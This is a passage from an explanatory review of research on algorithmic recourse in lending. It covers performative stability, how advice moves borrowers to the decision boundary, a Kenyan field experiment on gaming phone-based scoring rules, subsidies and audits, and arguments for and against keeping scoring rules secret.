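Avasarala and colleagues (July 2026) design the rule and the advice together, whereas the methods so far change only one of them. Their lender scores people by a weighted sum of their features and recommends the action that best balances a higher score against the effort required. A causal graph determines how each action changes the person's other features and true outcome. The lender then refits the weights to people's changed features and outcomes, issues new advice, and repeats. If the process settles, it ends at a *performatively stable* model, one that retraining no longer changes.

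The process provably settles when people's responses are weak enough. It was tested on simulated loan applicants with seven features and on the 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, whose data was condensed to six features. Full retraining settled within a few rounds on the Taiwanese data, but failed to settle on the simulated data when responses were strong. The resulting models had lower prediction error than a model that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew as responses got stronger.

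This is encouraging evidence about prediction but weaker evidence about gaming, because the experiments measure prediction error and which features people change, not how many people improve. The Taiwanese clients never received any advice, and their outcomes in the test are scores from a fitted model, not later repayments. In the simulated data, the printed formula for the loan score generally gives people with more income and savings a lower score, although the paper treats higher scores as better. This may be an error in the write-up, but it makes the advice in that test hard to interpret.

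### What if nobody knows the causal graph?

Both approaches depend on causal knowledge that a lender may not have. König and colleagues concede that causal graphs are rarely available in practice and that hidden common causes are difficult to check for. Avasarala and colleagues assume the graph is given and use regression to estimate the strength of its links. If a link points the wrong way, the regression will still produce an estimate for it, and the lender may recommend gaming while believing it is recommending improvement.

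The objection is serious for the guarantees, which hold only if the causal assumptions do. But it isn't a reason to prefer ordinary counterfactual explanations as advice. A lender that expects people who follow the advice to repay at the same rate as those who already have the recommended features also makes a causal assumption, and an extreme one. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work that treated true quality as a fixed function of a person's features. They describe this as the strongest possible causal model.

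Even without the full graph, a lender could leave out recommendations that are very unlikely to help, such as opening a twelfth credit line. It could also run an experiment, giving a piece of advice to a random half of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, lending to people in both halves whether or not they followed it, and comparing repayment. This would cost money, since some of those loans would go bad. But in the example with γ = 0.6, the lender mainly needs to know whether the share who improve is nearer 10% or 40%, which it could learn from the experiment.

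### Honest effort and the decision boundary

Advice can make decisions less accurate even when it works and nobody intends to cheat. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) explain why in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*. The smallest change that wins approval moves a person only to the decision boundary, where the model is least certain about her.

Suppose a rule approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Refusing someone with a 10% chance is a mistake one time in ten. If she follows the advice and actually raises her chance to 50%, the rule approves her, which is a mistake half the time. She is a better borrower than before, but the decision about her is more likely to be wrong. Similarly, ordinary explanations improved only 41% of people in the test where every feature was a cause, because the advice stopped at the boundary, where the chance of a good outcome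 was about one half.

In an example that Fokkema and colleagues solved exactly, the error rate without recourse is about 0.1. With recourse, the half of the population that was initially refused moves to the decision boundary. If the move truly changes their chances of a good outcome, half of the decisions about them are wrong, which contributes 0.25 to the error rate. Errors about people who were already approved add 0.06, for a total of 0.31. If their chances don't change, the total error rate is 0.5. Fokkema and colleagues avoid calling this second case gaming, because people may follow useless advice in good faith.

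Fokkema and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their experiments on census and home-loan data, where they simulated the outcomes after people changed. For example, the error of a standard model (logistic regression) on the census data rose from 0.21 to 0.30. One exception was a model built from many decision trees, whose error fell from 0.15 to 0.05 with the same explanation method. They suggest that such exceptions may arise when a model is poor at identifying the people it should refuse. They conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial and needs rethinking.

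That conclusion is too broad for lending, where cutoffs can be much higher than one half. At a cutoff of 85%, someone who truly reaches the boundary defaults only 15% of the time. Approving her is then more likely to be a mistake than refusing her was only if her original chance of repaying was below 15%. Accuracy also differs from utility. A borrower who truly reaches the cutoff brings the lender neither a gain nor a loss on average, but she may suffer badly if she defaults. Advice that takes people well past the boundary would reduce this risk, which is another reason to prefer the harder of the student's two plans.

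A lender that expects people to follow its advice may instead move the boundary. Fokkema and colleagues show that it can often set a stricter rule under which the same people get loans as without recourse. If following the advice improves people, some of them must now lower their risk of default to get a loan, and the lender makes fewer mistakes. If it doesn't, the lender makes as many mistakes as without recourse, and borrowers are like the parents who had to buy books to meet the school's raised cutoff.

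## How much gaming does disclosure cause, and does it justify secrecy?

All the tests of advice described so far simulated how people respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report a field experiment with real people, only some of whom saw the decision rule. On average, the standard rules became about 23% less accurate when people could see them, although part of the data does not fit that result.

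### The Kenyan experiment

The 1,557 participants, all smartphone owners in Nairobi, installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much like the Kenyan apps that grant small loans based on phone records. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app made weekly payments instead. It might offer up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to anyone whose phone use looked like that of a high earner. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only this offer. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

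The standard formula for income paid 0.625 shillings for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and deducted 0.395 for each text sent. Texting less for a week doesn't make anyone richer, so people who responded to the formula were gaming it.

The researchers model this response as a trade-off. A person who normally sends *x*₀ texts a week can send *x* instead, at a cost of ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)². If the formula pays β for each text, the best choice is

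*x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*.

The researchers estimated *c* for each behaviour beforehand by paying people to change one behaviour at a time. For texts sent, it was about 0.035 (in US cents, each worth roughly a shilling), so the income formula should make a typical person send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. If everyone made the same change, adjusting every payment by the same amount would keep the formula just as accurate. The formula loses accuracy because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others, so phone records reflect skill at gaming as well as income. The researchers estimate that a person at the 90th percentile of this skill finds it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.

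They also built *strategy-robust* rules, using the weights that should predict best after people have responded to the rules. The robust formula for income deducts only 0.107 shillings for each text sent and gives no weight to texts received.

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) has the most recent figures, which are averaged over several characteristics, including income, intelligence and marital status. The error is the typical gap (root mean square) between what people were paid under the rule and what they should have been paid given their true characteristics.

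| Rules and participants | Error, formula secret | Error, formula shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, everyone | $3.78 | $4.64 | +23% |
| Robust, everyone | $3.71 | $4.13 | +11% |
| Standard, no earlier practice | $5.12 | $4.68 | −9% |
| Robust, no earlier practice | $4.41 | $4.11 | −7% |

The estimates have changed between versions. The 2020 draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the loss from transparency at 23% for standard rules and about 8% for robust ones, while the 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put it at 17% and 6%. The 2025 paper gives 9.3% for robust rules because it compares a disclosed robust rule with a secret standard one. That is the relevant comparison for a lender that now keeps a standard rule secret and is considering adopting a robust rule and disclosing it.

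The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. Earlier in the study, the app had paid many participants to change behaviours that later appeared in the formulas. When these people were excluded, showing the formula did not increase the error. This makes the 23% figure less certain than it looks, but it doesn't prove that transparency is harmless, because the secret-formula figures for the remaining group are imprecise. Leaving out about a seventh of the observations raised the standard rules' error from $3.78 to $5.12, which suggests that a few small groups have a large influence on the average.

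The choice of characteristics may also have inflated the loss, because the researchers favoured those for which the standard and robust rules differed. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are easier to manipulate. On the other hand, people may try harder for a large loan than for a weekly prize of $10.

The experiment tested disclosure of a whole formula, which is much more than a refused borrower learns from one counterfactual explanation. Participants could use the sliders to find whichever change was easiest for them. They could not lie about their behaviour, because the app recorded it.

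### Copying approved profiles

*To Give or Not to Give?* examines what happens when people *can* lie. In its model, a lender with a fixed rule decides which refused applicants receive recourse. Applicants share information, for instance on an online forum, so each approved profile and each piece of advice becomes public with some probability. A refused applicant with recourse can follow it, which changes her actual features and her chance of repaying, or copy a public profile, which changes only what she reports. She chooses the option with the lower cost if that cost is less than 1, the value of approval, and otherwise does nothing. An applicant without recourse can only copy or do nothing.

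In an invented example, a lender gains 1 for each repaid loan and loses 1 for each default. A borrower who follows the lender's advice has an 80% chance of repaying, so lending to her gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. She posts the advice online, and two people with a 30% chance of repaying copy the profile it describes. Lending to each of them returns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. The three loans together lose 0.2, so the lender would have done better to tell her nothing. Recourse is especially tempting to copy because it usually lies near the decision boundary, closer to refused applicants than most approved profiles are.

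The paper tests the model on datasets about passing the bar exam, earning more than $50,000 a year and repaying credit. Each profile had a 70% chance of becoming public. As the lender gave recourse to a larger share of the people it refused, a smaller share of them followed it and a larger share misreported. A lender that maximises its own utility therefore often has reason to withhold recourse from most people, and sometimes from everyone.

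Withholding recourse harms honest applicants, who must either make a larger change to match an approved profile that is already public or stay refused. It also leaves some people with lying as the only feasible way to get approved. In the experiments, the burden often fell more heavily on already disadvantaged groups, such as non-white law students and women in the income data.

These results show what happens if lying is often easier than improving and nobody checks. They don't show how often real applicants lie, because the experiments set the difficulty of both options at random and the simulated lender accepted every report. The paper suggests that a bank might limit recourse to people whose features it can easily verify, so many borrowers would still get advice.

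### Subsidies and audits

The paper's remedy is to subsidise recourse. Free financial literacy courses would be one such subsidy. A subsidy of α reduces the cost of following advice from *c* to (1 − α)*c* but leaves the cost of lying unchanged. In the simulations, subsidies led more people to follow advice and fewer to misreport, and almost everyone followed the advice when doing so cost nothing.

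A subsidy that is too small can widen the gap between groups, because it helps only people who could nearly afford to follow the advice without it. The size needed to avoid this is unclear. The paper's results section describes subsidies of 0.4 or less as strong, but under the paper's own definition they are the weaker ones.

Audits are the main alternative. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (Estornell et al., 2023) proposes checking some reports and punishing false ones. Suppose an approval is worth 1 to a borrower, following the advice costs her 0.6, and lying costs her 0.2. A subsidy would have to cover more than two thirds of the cost of following the advice to make it cheaper than lying. If the lender instead audits 10% of reports and cancels any approval based on a lie, lying is still worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to her, compared with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for following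 the advice. To make lying the worse choice, the lender would have to add a fine of more than three times the value of the approval. If it audited more than 40% of reports, it wouldn't need a fine.

*To Give or Not to Give?* objects that audits make mistakes and that large fines can then ruin honest people. This is a good argument against rare audits with heavy fines, but a weaker one against a lender that routinely checks debts and income and merely withdraws an approval when the figures don't match, especially if the borrower can correct an error in her file. Subsidies avoid the problem, but someone has to pay for them, and the paper doesn't settle whether the benefits would justify the expense.

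### The case for secrecy

Many decision-makers would rather disclose less. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, collect examples of the argument that disclosure helps people game decisions. Tax authorities don't want cheats to know what triggers an audit. The FBI has resisted discussing its phone-tracking equipment in court, arguing that criminals would learn to evade it. Even Reddit, which published most of its code at the time, withheld the part that stops automated accounts from manipulating votes.

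Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) develop the concern more fully in *The Algorithm Game*, which describes automated decisions as a series of moves and countermoves. People adapt to the decision-maker's proxies, and the decision-maker adapts in turn, so it is not enough to ask whether people can game the current rule. The countermoves can also hurt people who never gamed anything. For instance, a lender might switch to features that nobody can change, which leaves more borrowers without recourse.

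But secrecy only slows this contest down. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a phone-based lender for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he had worked out the lender's rule, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

### When is gaming a real threat?

Cofone and Strandburg reply in their 2026 article that the danger is real but much narrower than blanket appeals to it suggest. They argue that a disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold. An example of a disclosure is the lender telling the woman with $3,250 of debt that it would have approved her if she had owed $1,000.

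1. *The proxy is loose enough to leave room for gaming.* The debt in her credit file is only a proxy for what she owes, because the file doesn't include private loans from relatives.
2. *The disclosure concerns something she can change.* She can change her recorded debt, but an explanation based on her age would give her nothing to manipulate.
3. *Changing it is worth the cost.* If her brother lends her $2,250 without interest, she can easily pay off the recorded debt. Borrowing the money at a ruinous rate might cost her more than the new loan is worth.
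4. *The change makes her look better without making her a better borrower.* If she now owes her brother the $2,250, this condition holds. If she paid off the debt from her earnings, it probably doesn't.

The example supports their claim that gaming needs more than disclosure. It also shows a limit of the test, since the same explanation can lead one borrower to improve and another to game, depending on where the money comes from. The lender therefore can't classify debt as simply safe or unsafe to disclose, but it could ask for bank statements that show how she paid.

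Another of their arguments, that people often can't tell which changes would help when a rule combines many variables, works less well for counterfactual explanations. In the Kenyan data, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded among participants who didn't see it, compared with 75.4% among those who did. But a counterfactual explanation removes this obstacle by naming a combination that works. The lender also can't count on people being unable to falsify its data. Cofone and Strandburg regard such falsification as rare, but the Colombian officials who learned the poverty formula also controlled the answers that went into it.

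### Secrecy as cover

Cofone and Strandburg also question the motives of decision-makers that ask for secrecy. They treat lenders, employers and agencies as agents who are supposed to serve the public but have interests of their own. These decision-makers may sincerely worry about gaming, or they may cite it to hide a careless or biased rule. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a CV-screening tool that Amazon developed, which systematically disadvantaged women.

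Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps its scoring rule secret to prevent gaming or to avoid embarrassment, because a weak proxy is both easier to game and more embarrassing to reveal. A lender that scores people by their number of credit lines has good reason to fear that applicants will open more of them. Finding a better predictor of repayment would often be a better remedy than secrecy, but a lender that can keep its rule secret has less reason to spend money on one.

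They propose starting with information that nobody can game. A borrower can't use a lender's overall error rate to get a loan, and she can't manipulate the lender's choice of training data. If the errors were much more common for one group, or mostly went in one direction, the lender would have to justify them or disclose more. Details that could help people cheat could go to an auditor instead of the public. This would make it easier to catch bad rules, but it wouldn't tell a refused borrower how to get a loan, so it can't replace recourse.

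### Between secrecy and full disclosure

Researchers have built several models of what happens when people know only part of a rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme and colleagues (2021) assume that people don't see the rule but try to learn it from examples of past decisions. They define the *price of opacity* as the decision-maker's error when the rule is secret minus its error when the rule is public, and show that it can be positive.

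The school that admits children by the number of books at home shows why a rule designed to be public can fail when people have to guess it. The school's defensive cutoff of 139 works only if families know how many books they need to buy. If the school keeps the cutoff secret, a family with 100 books might infer from its neighbours' results that 120 is enough. The family then buys only 20 books, and the school rejects a child it wanted to admit.

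In Kenya, the price of opacity was negative for the robust rules overall, since their error was $3.71 when secret and $4.13 when shown. It was positive among people without earlier practice, though the figures for them are less reliable. The participants had little chance to learn a secret formula, whereas Ghalme and colleagues study people who have examples to learn from, so their result applies better to a lender whose applicants share information with each other.

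*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) considers a decision-maker that reveals several possible rules without saying which one it will use. Suppose the school announces that its cutoff is either 100 or 139, and families treat the two as equally likely. Reaching 100 now gives only a 50% chance of admission, so a family with 61 books no longer buys enough to get there, though one with 81 still does. If the school then uses 100, it wrongly admits children from homes with 81 to 99 books, instead of 61 to 99. But families with 120 or more will buy extra books to be safe. The school must also sometimes use the 139 cutoff, or families will learn to ignore it, and each time the school uses it, children from homes with 100 to 119 books will be refused.

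The explanations that Vo and colleagues recommend reveal less than this. A person learns only one set of features that guarantees approval, but she can still judge whether reaching it is worthwhile and avoid harmful changes. A vaguer explanation could lead her to waste effort, as many people did in Vo and colleagues' simulation. It also wouldn't prevent gaming, since a woman who hears only that she has too much debt can still borrow money from her brother to pay it off.
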